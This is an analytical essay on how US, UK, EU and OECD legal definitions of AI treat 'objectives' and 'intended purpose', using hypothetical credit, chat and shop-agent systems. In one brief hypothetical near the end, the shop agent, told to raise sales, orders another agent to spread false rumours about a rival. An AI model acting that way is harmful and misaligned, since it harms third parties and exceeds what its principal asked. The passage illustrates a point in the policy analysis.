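In his entry on the 2020 Act in the handbook by Adams and colleagues, Nathan Walker argues that the Act covers generative AI because predictive modelling underlies generation. He accepts that someone could misread the definition as excluding creative and unpredictable outputs because it lacks the word "generate". His argument is right about the engineering, since GPT-3 assigns a probability to every possible next token. It is less secure as a reading of the Act, which refers to predictions "influencing real or virtual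 environments", because people are influenced by the finished limerick rather than the probabilities behind it. The ISO note on predictions supports Walker by showing that specialists use the word for generated text and images, but it appeared eighteen months after the Act, and no court has to follow it.

The Act's definition of machine learning also gives the generous reading some support. It describes machine learning as "an application of artificial intelligence" in which systems learn from data without explicit programming. GPT-3 is plainly machine learning, so Congress seems to have assumed that systems like it are AI. The argument is slightly circular, because something that is not AI cannot be an application of AI. Still, the definition is decent evidence of what the drafters assumed, and together with the odd results of the strict reading, it makes the generous reading the better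 one for the American text. The generous reading is also the better one for the ISO and NIST definitions.

### What "specific" adds

It is less clear whether the British regulations cover GPT-3. Read strictly, "a specific objective" fits GPT-3 less well than "a given set" of objectives, because a set can be large, but a company that trains a model to continue any text does not seem to have a specific objective in view. The singular should not matter, since under the UK's Interpretation Act 1978 singular words include the plural unless the context shows otherwise, but "specific objectives" would raise the same difficulty.

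The training objective offers a way around this, since the next-token loss is extremely specific. But "achieving" is an odd verb for a loss, because training reduces it without ever reaching a point where it has been achieved. The government also presumably cared about what AI could be used for rather than formulas.

On the generous reading, where each request supplies the specific objective, the same software could be AI for one prompt and not for the next. "Translate this letter into French" is as specific as predicting default, but "Tell me something interesting" is not. Such a result would be absurd, especially in a law about who may buy the company that makes the software. The word "enabling" avoids this problem, much as "can" does in the American Act. The technology needs no specific objective of its own, and only has to make it possible for someone to program or train software with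 one in view. Developers used GPT-3 this way when they built products on it. So the definition may cover general-purpose models rather well, as tools for making AI, even though it seems to exclude them.

The right reading depends partly on grammar. If "with a view to" modifies "programming or training", the objective must exist during development. If it modifies perceiving, interpreting and recommending, the objective only has to exist when the software runs. The phrase is on its own line after the list in the regulations, which suggests that it applies to all three activities but does not show whose objective it is.

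The list of purposes raises a similar question for a company that meets the definition. It is not obvious that the developer of a general-purpose model develops it *for* cyber security, even if many customers use it for that. This requirement is easier to meet, though, because a company needs only "one or more" of the purposes and may have any number of others. A developer that markets its model to security teams among other customers is probably covered, while one that merely knows about such uses has a better argument that it is not. If a company falls outside the schedule, the duty to notify does not apply, but the government can still call in a deal that it thinks may threaten national security.

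### Courts and agencies

The White House assumed the generous reading, under which a system without a preset task can still be AI. In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 adopted the 2020 Act's definition of AI. As the U.S. Code records, the order also defined generative AI as a class of AI models, and an AI model as a component that "implements AI technology". Without the generous reading, these definitions would be inconsistent. However, the order contained no argument for that reading and would not have bound a court. President Trump revoked it in 2025.

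The handbook by Adams and colleagues says that section 238(g), the older defence definition, has had no significant judicial interpretation. Walker's account of responses to the 2020 Act covers executive orders, state laws and industry support, but mentions no court ruling on "human-defined objectives". Companies have little reason to bring a case over the Act because it imposes few duties that they would want to escape. The ISO and NIST definitions could come before a judge only indirectly, for instance through a contract that refers to them.

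A dispute is easier to imagine in Britain, where a buyer who had failed to notify could argue that the company's model had no specific objective and that the deal was therefore valid. Planning to rely on this argument would be unwise, because notifying takes some time and paperwork, while being wrong makes the purchase void. Buyers in doubtful cases are therefore more likely to notify the government as a precaution than to end up in court.

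## The European draft meets models without an intended purpose

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, ten months after OpenAI opened GPT-3 to developers. The proposal took its definition of AI largely from the OECD. It defined an AI system as software developed with at least one technique listed in Annex I that "can, for a given set of human-defined objectives", generate outputs that influence its surroundings. A mistake about scope would have more serious consequences than under the American Act of 2020, because the European law would impose duties on companies, backed by fines.

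The draft used purpose in two tests. The objectives clause was part of the test for whether a product was AI, and the product's intended purpose then determined whether it was high-risk. Nearly all the demanding duties applied only to high-risk systems. System B, the general-purpose chat model, meets the definition fairly easily, but the second test is hard to apply to it.

### A definition that left the sorting to Annex I

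The case for reading the objectives clause generously, so that people can supply the objectives during use, is stronger for the European draft than for the American Act. Both texts say "can", but the Commission also lists "content" first among the outputs, so a text such as a limerick clearly counts as an output.

That reading means the clause excludes little, as in the American Act, so Annex I had to separate AI from other software. It listed machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which apply rules that specialists supply; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods. Both credit scorecards that Poretschkin describes would probably have counted as AI, including the one people built by hand.

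Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, report that some companies pushed for a narrower definition to keep their products out of the law, while consumer groups wanted a broad one. The list of techniques was the natural point of dispute, because the reference to human-defined objectives covers a spreadsheet that fits a trend line as much as it covers a neural network. But the list was a weak basis for a law because, as Trincado Castán (2024) points out in *The legal concept of artificial intelligence*, researchers have no agreed classification of AI techniques.

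### How the draft used intended purpose

Under the proposal, as elsewhere in EU product law, a system's intended purpose was the use its provider stated, including the context and conditions of that use. The provider was the company that developed the system and put it on the market. A regulator could therefore identify the intended purpose by reading the provider's documents, without a theory of the software's own objectives.

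In EU product safety law, the same object can face different requirements depending on its intended purpose. Boine and Rolnick give the example of geotextiles, permeable fabrics that drain or reinforce the ground. A manufacturer follows one European standard when it sells the fabric for roads and another when it sells it for dams. Purpose matters in consumer law too. A French court cancelled the sale of a pony because it was two centimetres taller than advertised. The seller had sold it for competitions, which it was too tall to enter. The difference would not have mattered for most other purposes.

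System A, the credit classifier, suits this way of thinking. Its classification takes five steps:

1. Its developers used machine learning, which is in Annex I.
2. It predicts default, which is an objective that people chose, and the prediction influences who gets a loan. It is therefore an AI system.
3. The provider's documentation gives its intended purpose as assessing loan applicants.
4. Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, includes evaluating people's creditworthiness, so the system is high-risk.
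5. The purpose then determines what the duties require. The provider has to test the system against measures and thresholds that suit the purpose, make it accurate enough for that purpose, and use data with the right statistical properties for the people it will score.

System B passes the first two steps. At the third, its provider might describe it as an assistant for writing, coding and answering questions. Annex III lists no such use, so B would not be high-risk, and its provider would have to do little more than tell users that they are dealing with a machine.

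This result is defensible until a small lender starts pasting loan applications into the chat window. B will produce a rating if asked, although the software hasn't changed. Boine and Rolnick cite an experiment that used a language model to reproduce the scores of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The lender's use is on the high-risk list, but nobody chose B's training data to represent loan applicants or tested how well B predicts default. Boine and Rolnick conclude that a user who simply deployed such a system in a high-risk setting would break the law.

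B's developer could not easily prevent this by complying in advance. The draft required providers to manage risks throughout a system's life, partly by designing out foreseeable risks. This assumes that the system has a purpose before it is built. A cautious developer would need suitable data and accuracy targets for lending, recruitment, asylum claims, exam marking and every other listed use. A geotextile manufacturer can adapt its fabric to two standards, but building a separate version of B for each use would defeat the point of a general-purpose model.

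### An older picture of AI

Boine and Rolnick explain the mismatch historically. Until the late 2010s, they argue, people generally thought of AI systems as agents that make and carry out plans, and the Commission's definition of April 2018 reflected this. Then public debate turned to "algorithms". In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. COMPAS is mostly a statistical regression that uses five or six variables, such as age and number of previous arrests. Its maker did not call it AI, but journalists and policymakers often did. The Cambridge Analytica scandal followed in 2018, involving a political consultancy that used fairly simple correlations between Facebook likes and personality traits to target voters.

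On this account, the Commission came to see AI as statistical software with a single use, whose harms depend on where people use it and on flaws in its data. Product safety law suits software like that. Boine and Rolnick classify 18 of the 21 high-risk uses they take from the 2021 draft as helping to determine someone's access to a service or exercise of a right.

The timing supports Boine and Rolnick's argument. The Commission set out its approach in a White Paper in February 2020 and kept it in the proposal of April 2021, even though GPT-3 had appeared in June 2020. They call this path dependence, meaning that earlier decisions constrained later ones. Their evidence for what influenced the Commission is more mixed. They count 2,190 Google Scholar results for papers from 2017 to 2020 that mention COMPAS, ProPublica and bias, but this shows only that academics were interested. The White Paper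 is better evidence, because bias in predicting reoffending was one of its few concrete examples of harm.

The objectives clause complicates the account of a move from agents to software. The Commission started its definition with "software", but it took the phrase "for a given set of human-defined objectives" from the OECD, whose experts had adapted it from the textbook description of agents. The draft therefore combined an agent's objectives with a statistical program's techniques. Neither part was designed for software that gets a new task from each user.

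### Whether risk arises only in use

A good defence of the Commission's approach is that a model does not affect anyone's loan application until someone uses it to assess one. The *Explanatory Memorandum* to the European Commission's proposal justifies the draft as proportionate because it imposes regulatory burdens only when a system is likely to pose high risks to safety or fundamental rights. Regulating a general-purpose model for everything it might do would burden the developer of a poetry assistant because somebody else might use the same model to screen job applicants. BusinessEurope, a federation of employers' organisations, objected on these grounds, saying that broad rules for general-purpose systems defied "the logic of the risk-based approach". It also warned that such rules would cut Europe off from systems that use general-purpose AI in high-risk areas.

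A company that builds a loan-scoring product on B can state the product's purpose. It knows who the applicants are and can test the product on past loans, so steps three to five work again. This answers part of Boine and Rolnick's case, because a bank does not need B's training data to measure how often the finished product is wrong.

The bank does need B's developer to tell it how the model was built and whose data went into it. Boine and Rolnick doubt that the schools and local authorities that use many high-risk systems could obtain this information or adapt a model themselves. They expect these users to break the rules, avoid general-purpose systems in high-risk settings, or take on work they cannot afford. The defence therefore works only if the law also requires the developer to help, and the 2021 draft put no such duty on the provider of a system that was not high-risk.

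It also works badly for faults that affect every use of a model. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* describes reports of lawyers in the United States and South Africa filing documents that cited court cases a language model had invented. Annex III covered systems that help judicial authorities research the law, but not systems that help lawyers. The model is about as likely to invent cases whoever is using it, and its developer is in the best position to reduce the problem.

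Another of Boine and Rolnick's examples is weaker evidence about general-purpose models, because it involves a model with a clear intended purpose. Researchers repurposed a drug-discovery model to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and it generated 40,000 molecules that could possibly be used as chemical weapons. The danger came from what the model could do, so the example counts against relying on purpose even for specialised software.

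Discrimination in lending depends on the applicants and on how the bank uses the score, so it makes sense to regulate the bank. Invented citations and dangerous capabilities are better addressed by regulating the developer. A law that covers both kinds of harm needs to place duties on both developers and the organizations that use their models.

### The Council separates objectives from purpose

Before the final negotiations, two other institutions had to agree their own versions of the Act: the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, and the elected European Parliament. Between them they changed both the objectives clause and the treatment of general-purpose systems:

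| Text | Objectives clause | General-purpose systems or models |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | No special rules |
| Council draft, November 2021 | "infers how to achieve a given set of human-defined objectives" | No intended purpose, and no duties merely for being on the market |
| Council's agreed text, December 2022 | "infers how to achieve a given set of objectives" | Some high-risk requirements, after the Commission specifies how they apply |
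| Parliament, June 2023 | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Duties in the Act itself for providers of foundation models |

Slovenia prepared the first draft from the Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), while holding the Council's rotating presidency. The draft's covering note says the new wording, "infers how to achieve", was partly meant to keep traditional software out. The objectives clause could now help exclude a payroll program, for example, because although the program serves an objective, its programmers have already specified how to achieve it.

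This wording arguably fits B better than A. A's developers decided in advance that it would predict default, and training found the weights for that task. The finished classifier only applies those weights to each applicant, whereas B has to work out how to plan a wedding when somebody asks it to. A would still have qualified, because the draft kept machine learning in Annex I and did not require the inference to happen during use. But the clause now described what a system does with an objective, as well as where the objective comes from.

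The same draft provided that general-purpose AI systems "shall not be considered as having an intended purpose". Placing one on the market would not in itself trigger any of the Act's requirements. Yet the draft called them AI systems, which it defined as having a given set of human-defined objectives. The two provisions are consistent only if a system can have objectives in the required sense without having an intended purpose. That supports the generous reading of the clause, although the drafters may not have compared the two provisions.

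Denying that these systems had an intended purpose had odd effects elsewhere in the draft. It defined a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, foreseeable misuse as use outside that purpose, and putting into service as supplying a system for that purpose. Under a literal reading, B would have no performance, and nobody could misuse it or put it into service. A court would no doubt have found a way around this, but the drafters could not remove purpose from one definition without affecting several others.

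France held the presidency next and reversed course. According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*, member states discussed the new text on 17 May 2022. Boine and Rolnick explain that the text applied most of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might have high-risk uses, unless the provider explicitly excluded those uses in its instructions. They expected providers to exclude them. A regulator can easily look up a system's intended purpose because the provider writes it down, but this would also have let providers avoid the requirements by adding an exclusion to the instructions.

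### How "human-defined" left the Council's text

In July 2022, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) still had the word "human-defined" in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before a law's binding articles. Another recital described machine learning as learning from data "to solve an application problem". This is a good description of how a developer makes System A, but a poor one of how OpenAI pre-trained GPT-3, which had no particular application.

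In October the Czech presidency revised the first of these recitals. It explained in the covering note to the Council of the EU's fourth compromise draft of the *Proposal for a Regulation* (2022) that humans give AI systems their final objectives, while the systems may set intermediary objectives without human intervention. This fits System C, the shop agent, because the shopkeeper sets the final objective of raising sales and C decides on its own to rewrite the product pages.

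By November the definition itself referred only to "a given set of objectives". The covering note to the Council of the EU's agreed *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) does not explain why "human-defined" was removed. The October revision suggests it was removed because it would be wrong for objectives that a system sets for itself. But the definition kept "given", so a company could still argue that somebody has to supply the objectives beforehand.

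The Council also deleted Annex I and put machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches into the definition instead. It accepted that some of the high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems, so B's developer would eventually have duties. It left the Commission to specify how the requirements would apply in a later implementing act, after a consultation and an impact assessment.

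### ChatGPT and the Parliament's text

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that closely resembles System B, on 30 November 2022. The member states' ambassadors had already agreed on the Council's text, and ministers adopted it on 6 December (Council of the EU, *General Approach on AI Act*, 2022). Of the three institutions, only the Parliament could still easily respond to ChatGPT, because it had not yet adopted its position.

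Boine and Rolnick write in their introduction that ChatGPT made European policymakers realise the draft had a significant gap. This slightly overstates ChatGPT's role, since by their own account the Council was working on general-purpose systems a year earlier. ChatGPT more plausibly made the issue urgent. The Council had been content to leave the details for later, while the Parliament wrote duties into the Act itself.

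The Parliament's definition of June 2023, which Boine and Rolnick reproduce, covers machine-based systems built for varying degrees of autonomy that can, "for explicit or implicit objectives", produce outputs affecting physical or virtual environments. It omits "given", "set" and "human-defined", the words that provide the main textual support for the strict reading. A user's request to B is an explicit objective. An implicit one might be B's tendency to write long answers, or the general aim of following instructions, but the definition includes no method for identifying implicit objectives.

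The new wording easily covers general-purpose models, but the clause excludes almost nothing, because nearly every program has at least an implicit objective. The definition also dropped the Council's word "infers" and its reference to techniques. According to the accompanying recital, capabilities such as learning, reasoning and modelling should distinguish AI from simpler software, but the definition mentions none of them. That left mainly autonomy to exclude ordinary programs. The OECD adopted the same phrase about objectives later that year, and the final Act kept it.

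The recital also states that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose in a specific context. The Slovenian draft had implied this, and the Parliament made it explicit. For example, B's objective can be to answer the question it is given, while a hospital's intended purpose for a product built on B is to summarise patients' notes.

The Parliament created duties for developers of foundation models that do not depend on an intended purpose. Its text defines foundation models as models trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. Providers would have to reduce foreseeable risks, check their data sources for bias, register their models in an EU database, and give companies that build on the models enough documentation to meet their own obligations. A developer can do all of this before anyone decides to use the model for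 lending, which fixes the problem of timing.

It does not fully replace intended purpose in the fifth step. The Parliament required "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability and safety, among other qualities. For A, the purpose determines what is appropriate, because a bank can work out how many wrong predictions are too many. For a foundation model, the same error rate might be harmless in a quiz and disastrous in a hospital. Boine and Rolnick add that nobody could make such models predictable at the time, or test them with every possible input. They argue that legislators should not lower the standard to whatever companies could manage, and that companies should not release their systems until they have proved them safe.

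The Council and the Parliament still had to reconcile their versions. The Council of the EU's negotiating note on the *Proposal for a Regulation* (28 November 2023) describes the Council as regulating general-purpose systems and the Parliament as regulating the models inside them, for much the same reasons. The note proposed doing both, with a new category of general-purpose AI models and separate rules for systems. If people could use a general-purpose system directly for at least one high-risk purpose, its provider would have to list the possible high-risk uses in the instructions and meet requirements adapted to such systems. Under the French draft, a provider could have used the instructions to avoid the requirements.

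## The OECD drops "human-defined" in 2023

While the European negotiators argued over their texts, the OECD was revising the definition they had all started from. Its member countries began discussing the revision in November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month, so it can hardly have prompted the review, though it was famous long before the review ended. According to the background note in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, since updated), the organisation's digital policy committee approved a new definition on 16 October 2023. The OECD's governing council adopted it on 8 November.

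The timeline in the handbook by Adams and colleagues dates the new definition to 2024. This is probably because ministers revised the Recommendation on 3 May of that year, though they did not change the definition of an AI system. In one addition, they called on the people who build and run AI to address risks from uses outside a system's intended purpose, so the Recommendation now refers to both objectives and purpose, in different places.

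### The two texts compared

| 2019 | 2023 | The OECD's reason |
|---|---|---|
| "can, for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | To clarify that objectives may be of either sort |
| "make" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate" | To stress the role of input, which may come from people or machines |
| "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | To make clear that the Recommendation applies to generative AI |
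| "influencing real or virtual environments" | "that can influence physical or virtual environments" | Clarity, and agreement with other international texts |
| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" | Some systems keep changing after release |

In a post explaining the changes, the OECD gives another reason for the last one. Readers could take the old wording to describe a single system whose autonomy rises and falls over time, when the OECD meant that some systems have more autonomy than others.

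The background note gives no reason for moving "can", which was the best textual support for a broad reading of the American statute. In the new sentence, "can" applies only to the system's influence on its surroundings. The move makes little difference to System B, the general-purpose chat model, because the new definition omits both "given set" and "human-defined", so nobody has to explain how B serves objectives of that kind.

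The note calls the new objectives clause a clarification, which implies that the 2019 text already covered systems with implicit objectives. An unsigned news report, *OECD's Revised AI Definition*, states that the OECD removed "human-defined" to cover systems that can learn new objectives, which would be a larger change. The OECD did not settle whether "human-defined" had been a condition for meeting the definition or only a description.

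The change from "make" to "infers how to generate" stresses the role of input and also excludes machines that produce outputs without inferring anything, though applying that exclusion requires a definition of inference. The OECD's post on what AI is explains that inference usually means the step in which a finished system turns inputs into outputs, but that here it also covers the building phase, when developers derive a model from data. System A, the credit classifier, therefore qualifies even if the finished product only multiplies an applicant's details by fixed weights, because training produced those weights.

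Adding "content" to the list of outputs solved a smaller problem: under the 2019 wording, someone had to argue that a generated poem was a prediction. Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and colleagues, who analysed the terms in the drafts of the EU's AI Act, concluded that a definition with "content" among its outputs already covers generative AI. The words "such as" also make the list open-ended, so a new kind of output would not require another revision.

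### Paris and Brussels

The European Parliament's negotiators had agreed on the phrase "explicit or implicit objectives" by March 2023, eight months before the OECD voted to adopt it, and Parliament voted for it in June. *EU AI Act definition of AI aligns with OECD definition*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, printed the text that the news service Euractiv had seen. That text contained both this phrase and "physical or virtual environments".

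Although the dates alone suggest that the OECD copied the Parliament, the article described the Parliament's text as effectively the OECD's own. However, the OECD sentence the article printed for comparison was the 2019 one, which has neither phrase. Agence Europe also reported that the Parliament had aligned its definition with the OECD's at the request of several political groups and industry organisations.

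The most likely explanation is that the Parliament's negotiators were working from the OECD's unfinished revision. By March the OECD's talks had been going on for four months. According to *OECD's Revised AI Definition*, members of the Parliament knew that a new text was coming and worded theirs to anticipate it. They are unlikely to have guessed two phrases exactly, so they had probably seen a draft or spoken to someone who had. That would not have been difficult, since many EU governments are OECD members and Commission officials had sat on the OECD's expert group in 2018. The evidence is thin, however, and the OECD could have taken one or both phrases from the Parliament.

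Other parts of the OECD's new sentence probably came from EU drafts. The Council of the EU's draft of November 2021 described a system that "infers how to achieve" its objectives, a year before the OECD began its review. The word "inference" was common in technical writing and appears in the American Act of 2020, but "infers how to" is less common, and neither the OECD's 2019 sentence nor the Parliament's text has it. The word "content" was in the Commission's proposal of April 2021 and in the ISO standard of 2022, but not in the text that Biometric Update printed.

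However, the OECD changed what the system has to infer. The Council's draft requires a system to infer how to achieve its objectives, while the OECD's definition requires it to infer how to generate outputs, and the objectives are only what the outputs are "for". A system that pursues no goal in any interesting sense can meet the OECD's definition more easily.

In its post on the changes, the OECD gave alignment with the EU and Japan as an aim, and Sun and colleagues quote a similar statement from the explanatory memorandum that followed. During the EU negotiations, the digital rights group CDT Europe reported that Spain, which then held the Council's presidency, considered the Parliament's definition too broad. Other governments wanted to keep the Council's version, and a growing number preferred to postpone the discussion until September so that the OECD could finish its revision. Within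 the Parliament, according to Biometric Update, the Parliament's definition had been the narrower option, closer to what conservative groups wanted.

According to *OECD's Revised AI Definition*, the negotiators suspended their talks on the definition and received the new text in mid-October. The following April, the OECD (2024) reported to its ministers that the AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI had adopted its updated definition.

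Sun and colleagues call this a "bidirectional feedback loop", which seems right. It also makes the agreement between the OECD and EU texts poor evidence that the wording is sound, because each body could justify its choice by pointing to the other, and many of the same governments had a vote in both.

### Four kinds of objective

The new definition does not explain what an implicit objective is. The OECD's committee approved an explanatory memorandum on 15 December 2023, and the OECD (2024) published it on 5 March. It sorts objectives into four kinds, which can overlap in the same system:

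1. *Explicit and human-defined.* The developer writes the objective into the system, for example as the formula that training minimises. Examples include simple classifiers, game-playing programs and planning algorithms.
2. *Implicit in rules.* People write rules into the system but not the reasons for them. A self-driving car may have a rule to stop at a red light. Its designer wanted to avoid accidents and obey the law, but neither aim appears anywhere in the program.
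3. *Implicit in training data.* The system learns to imitate data and takes on objectives that nobody programmed. The main example is a large language model trained to imitate how people write. Its engineers may not know which objectives the data contain.
4. *Not fully known in advance.* The system finds out what people want by interacting with them. A recommender system, for instance, can use feedback to narrow down what each user likes.

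Like the textbook's vacuum cleaner, the car serves a goal that its program does not contain. A payroll program can do the same. If it has a rule to deduct tax from salaries above a certain amount, compliance with tax law is implicit in that rule, so the objectives clause does not exclude the program. In its post on the memorandum, the OECD describes its definition as inclusive and advises that people who apply it may need additional criteria to narrow it.

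Only the word "infers" could then exclude the payroll program, and the memorandum makes that harder to argue. Sun and colleagues found that the memorandum uses "model" in several conflicting senses, including a representation of the world, a component of a system, and a function that turns inputs into outputs. The OECD also describes a model as the component that makes inferences. If every function from inputs to outputs were a model, and using a model were inference, then looking up a deduction in a table of tax rates would count as inference. The OECD surely did not intend this, but its explanation does not clearly rule it out.

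### The classifier and the chat model

System A belongs under "explicit and human-defined", where the OECD lists simple classifiers. It would be harder to place if the bank had trained it on the past decisions of loan officers instead of records of who defaulted. The training formula and the explicit objective of predicting accurately would be the same, but A would now imitate the officers. If they had tended to refuse people from a certain neighbourhood, A would learn to do that too, and the bank might not know that the data contained this preference. A would then have a second objective, which came from the data and not from its developers.

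System B has both explicit and implicit objectives from the start. Its developers chose the next-token loss and wrote it down, so that objective is explicit and human-defined. The OECD nevertheless uses language models to illustrate objectives implicit in training data, reasoning that nobody explicitly programs the ultimate objective and the model acquires it by learning to emulate the data. The people who wrote the training text were trying to sell cars, comfort friends or win lawsuits. The loss contains no term for any of these aims, but a model that predicts sales letters well can also write text aimed at selling something.

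RLHF adds more objectives of this sort, such as the preference for long answers that models pick up from human raters. In its post on the changes, the OECD gives ChatGPT as an example of a system with implicit objectives. "Not fully known in advance" fits B less closely, because the recommender in the OECD's example learns each user's tastes during use, whereas B's reward model learned from labelers before release. B can ask a user what they want and adjust its answer, but its parameters usually stay the same.

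None of the four kinds fits a user's instruction well. "Translate this letter into French" is explicit and comes from a human, but the OECD's first kind requires the *developer* to encode the objective. The memorandum covers instructions separately and says that prompts can "supplement design objectives" while a system is in use. *OECD's Revised AI Definition* reports the same point from a draft and connects it to foundation models.

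The remark gives official support to the idea that a system can acquire objectives after its release, which the strict reading of the 2019 text ruled out. But "supplement" understates the role of a prompt in B, whose design objective of following instructions has almost no content without a prompt.

The memorandum also lacks a test for deciding which patterns in the data are objectives. A model trained on ordinary web pages learns to make spelling mistakes in the same way that it learns to persuade, but few people would call bad spelling one of its objectives. A court deciding whether B is an AI system could ignore this problem, since B has a training objective and receives instructions. It would be serious under a law that required a company to disclose its system's objectives or test whether the system met them.

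### Mitchell's criticism

In the 2026 handbook by Adams and colleagues, the computer scientist Margaret Mitchell criticizes the revision more broadly. She thinks the OECD inserted machine-learning terms in ways that confuse both regulators and developers, and her first example is "implicit objective".

Mitchell suggests that the OECD may have meant an objective function, the formula that training minimises. But developers generally define that formula explicitly, and it is not the same as a person's high-level goal. On her account, an implicit objective is one that a system defines for itself to reach a goal a person has stated. If someone tells a system to make a sandwich, it might set itself the objectives of getting the bread out of the refrigerator and cutting it. She allows that the OECD may have meant something else, and finds the phrase unclear either way.

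The OECD mostly meant something different from Mitchell. In its red-light example, the car's rule is explicit but the reason for it is implicit, whereas in her sandwich example the steps are implicit. But the OECD also refers to the "implicit sub-objectives" that some systems develop, which is close to Mitchell's sense. "Implicit" therefore covers the unstated reason for a rule, the unstated steps towards a goal, and whatever a model learns from its data. A regulator who asked a company to list its system's implicit objectives could not be sure which of these the company would report. Mitchell's entry does not discuss the OECD's memorandum, which supports her complaint about clarity more than it answers it.

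She also objects to "infers". In ordinary English the word suggests reasoning and judgement, so it can lead people to believe that the system thinks. She argues that the word also excludes older AI, such as ELIZA, an early chatbot that followed hand-written rules, and Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Weather forecasting based on the equations of physics would qualify, though people do not usually call it AI.

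The OECD would reject at least the Deep Blue example. In its post on the memorandum, it explains that engineers gave Deep Blue the rules of chess, but that its good moves came largely from its ability to reason about how a game might continue. Both sides count Deep Blue as AI, so their dispute is about the word "infer". This is still a problem for regulators, who need a word that specialists use in the same way.

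Mitchell knows of nobody in industry who uses the new definition. In the same handbook, Nathan Walker reports wide industry support for the OECD's approach. He cites an endorsement from a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, but it dates from February 2023, so it concerned the old text.

### Whether the human is still there

Mitchell's most serious objection is that removing "human-defined" obscures people's role in making AI systems. She argues that the new sentence makes AI seem to exist apart from human creation and gives it a mystique that encourages hype. She would have preferred the OECD to say more about people's role, for instance by mentioning that common systems learn from data that people created.

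In the memorandum, the OECD answers the charge of mystique, but only as far as its own views are concerned. It says that a system's objectives can always be traced back to a human who started the system's development, even when the objectives are implicit.

The reply is weaker on who chose a particular objective, because the OECD also accepts that some systems develop sub-objectives and set objectives for other systems. Suppose the shopkeeper tells System C, the shop agent, to raise sales, and C orders its advertising agent to spread false rumours about a rival. The shopkeeper and the company that developed C both contributed to this objective, but neither chose it. The OECD's rule traces the objective to the company, which may never have heard of the shop. The shopkeeper set the goal of raising sales but gave no order about rivals.

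The OECD's assurance can still be true in such a case, but only because it requires so little. It is also true of Scherer's stamping machine, and it doesn't show that anyone knew what the system would aim at. The OECD returned to systems like C in a 2026 paper on agents.

The reply is also in the memorandum, which legislatures leave out when they copy the definition. They also leave out the rest of the OECD Recommendation, which clearly refers to people. It calls on "AI actors", including those who deploy or operate AI, to put its principles into practice and to provide for human oversight. Mitchell's criticism is therefore a little unfair to the Recommendation as a whole, but it applies fully to a statute that borrows only the definition.

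Restoring the old wording would also have drawbacks. Walker thinks "human-defined" is ideal for emphasising human responsibility but fails to account for agents that companies increasingly design to set their own aims. A maker could argue that such an agent was not AI under that definition. Walker proposes that Congress write "direct or indirect human-defined objectives" instead.

Walker's phrase would cover C's order about the rumours, because the order followed indirectly from the shopkeeper's instruction. It would exclude no more software than the OECD's version does, and a judge might still have to decide when a connection was too indirect to count. But it would keep a reference to people in the sentence that legislatures copy, which the OECD's memorandum cannot do.

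## What the objectives clause does in the EU AI Act

The Act's definition of an AI system, in Article 3(1), closely follows the OECD's. For the objectives clause, the negotiators settled on the Parliament's phrase, "for explicit or implicit objectives". The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the definition has applied since 2 February 2025, together with the Act's bans on certain practices.

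The European Commission divides the definition into seven elements. Villalobos-Quesada, in *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, examines how much each of them can exclude, and finds that six of the seven exclude little:

| Element | What it can exclude |
|---|---|
| 1. "a machine-based system" | Almost nothing, since all software runs on machines |
| 2. "varying levels of autonomy" | Unclear, because the Act sets no minimum level |
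| 3. "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Nothing, because "may" makes it optional |
| 4. "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Little, because either kind is enough |
| 5. "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Simpler software, though the boundary is unclear |
| 6. "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Little, because "such as" leaves the list open |
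| 7. "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Little, because a possible influence is enough |

According to the Commission, a system need not show every element of the definition throughout its life. Some may be present only while developers build it, and others only while people use it. An objective that mattered only during training therefore still counts. This helps System B, the general-purpose chat model, meet the definition, because nobody computes its next-token loss once it is answering questions.

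### Explicit and implicit objectives

The Commission's guidelines on the definition distinguish between explicit and implicit objectives. Explicit objectives are clearly stated goals that the developer encodes directly into the system, for example as a cost function or a cumulative reward to optimise. Implicit objectives are unstated goals that can be deduced from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. They may come from the training data or from the system's interaction with its environment.

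The Commission's account of objectives is a shorter version of the OECD's four kinds, with more emphasis on behaviour. It counts learned goals as objectives, but it also makes this element of the definition very easy to meet. For example, an observer can deduce from a thermostat's behaviour that it aims at a steady temperature. The Commission does not specify who should make the deduction or how strong the evidence must be.

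Under the Commission's guidelines, as in the OECD's scheme, System B has both explicit and implicit objectives. A user's instruction fits neither category in the guidelines, because it is clearly stated but the developer did not encode it. The OECD noted that prompts can supplement a system's design objectives, but the Commission left this out. The guidelines therefore omit the kind of objective that chatbot users know best, though this does not affect whether B is an AI system, since B has other objectives.

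### The corporate assistant

Recital 12 of the Act keeps the Parliament's point that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose. The Commission gives the example of a company's internal virtual assistant. Its objectives might be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately and with few failures, while its intended purpose might be to help a particular department carry out certain tasks.

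The Commission calls a system's objectives internal to the system and its purpose external. Whether a company's assistant serves its purpose depends partly on how well it answers. Its documents may also need a certain length or format, and staff may have to keep their questions within the department's field. The company also has to fit the assistant into its customer service work and provide instructions for using it.

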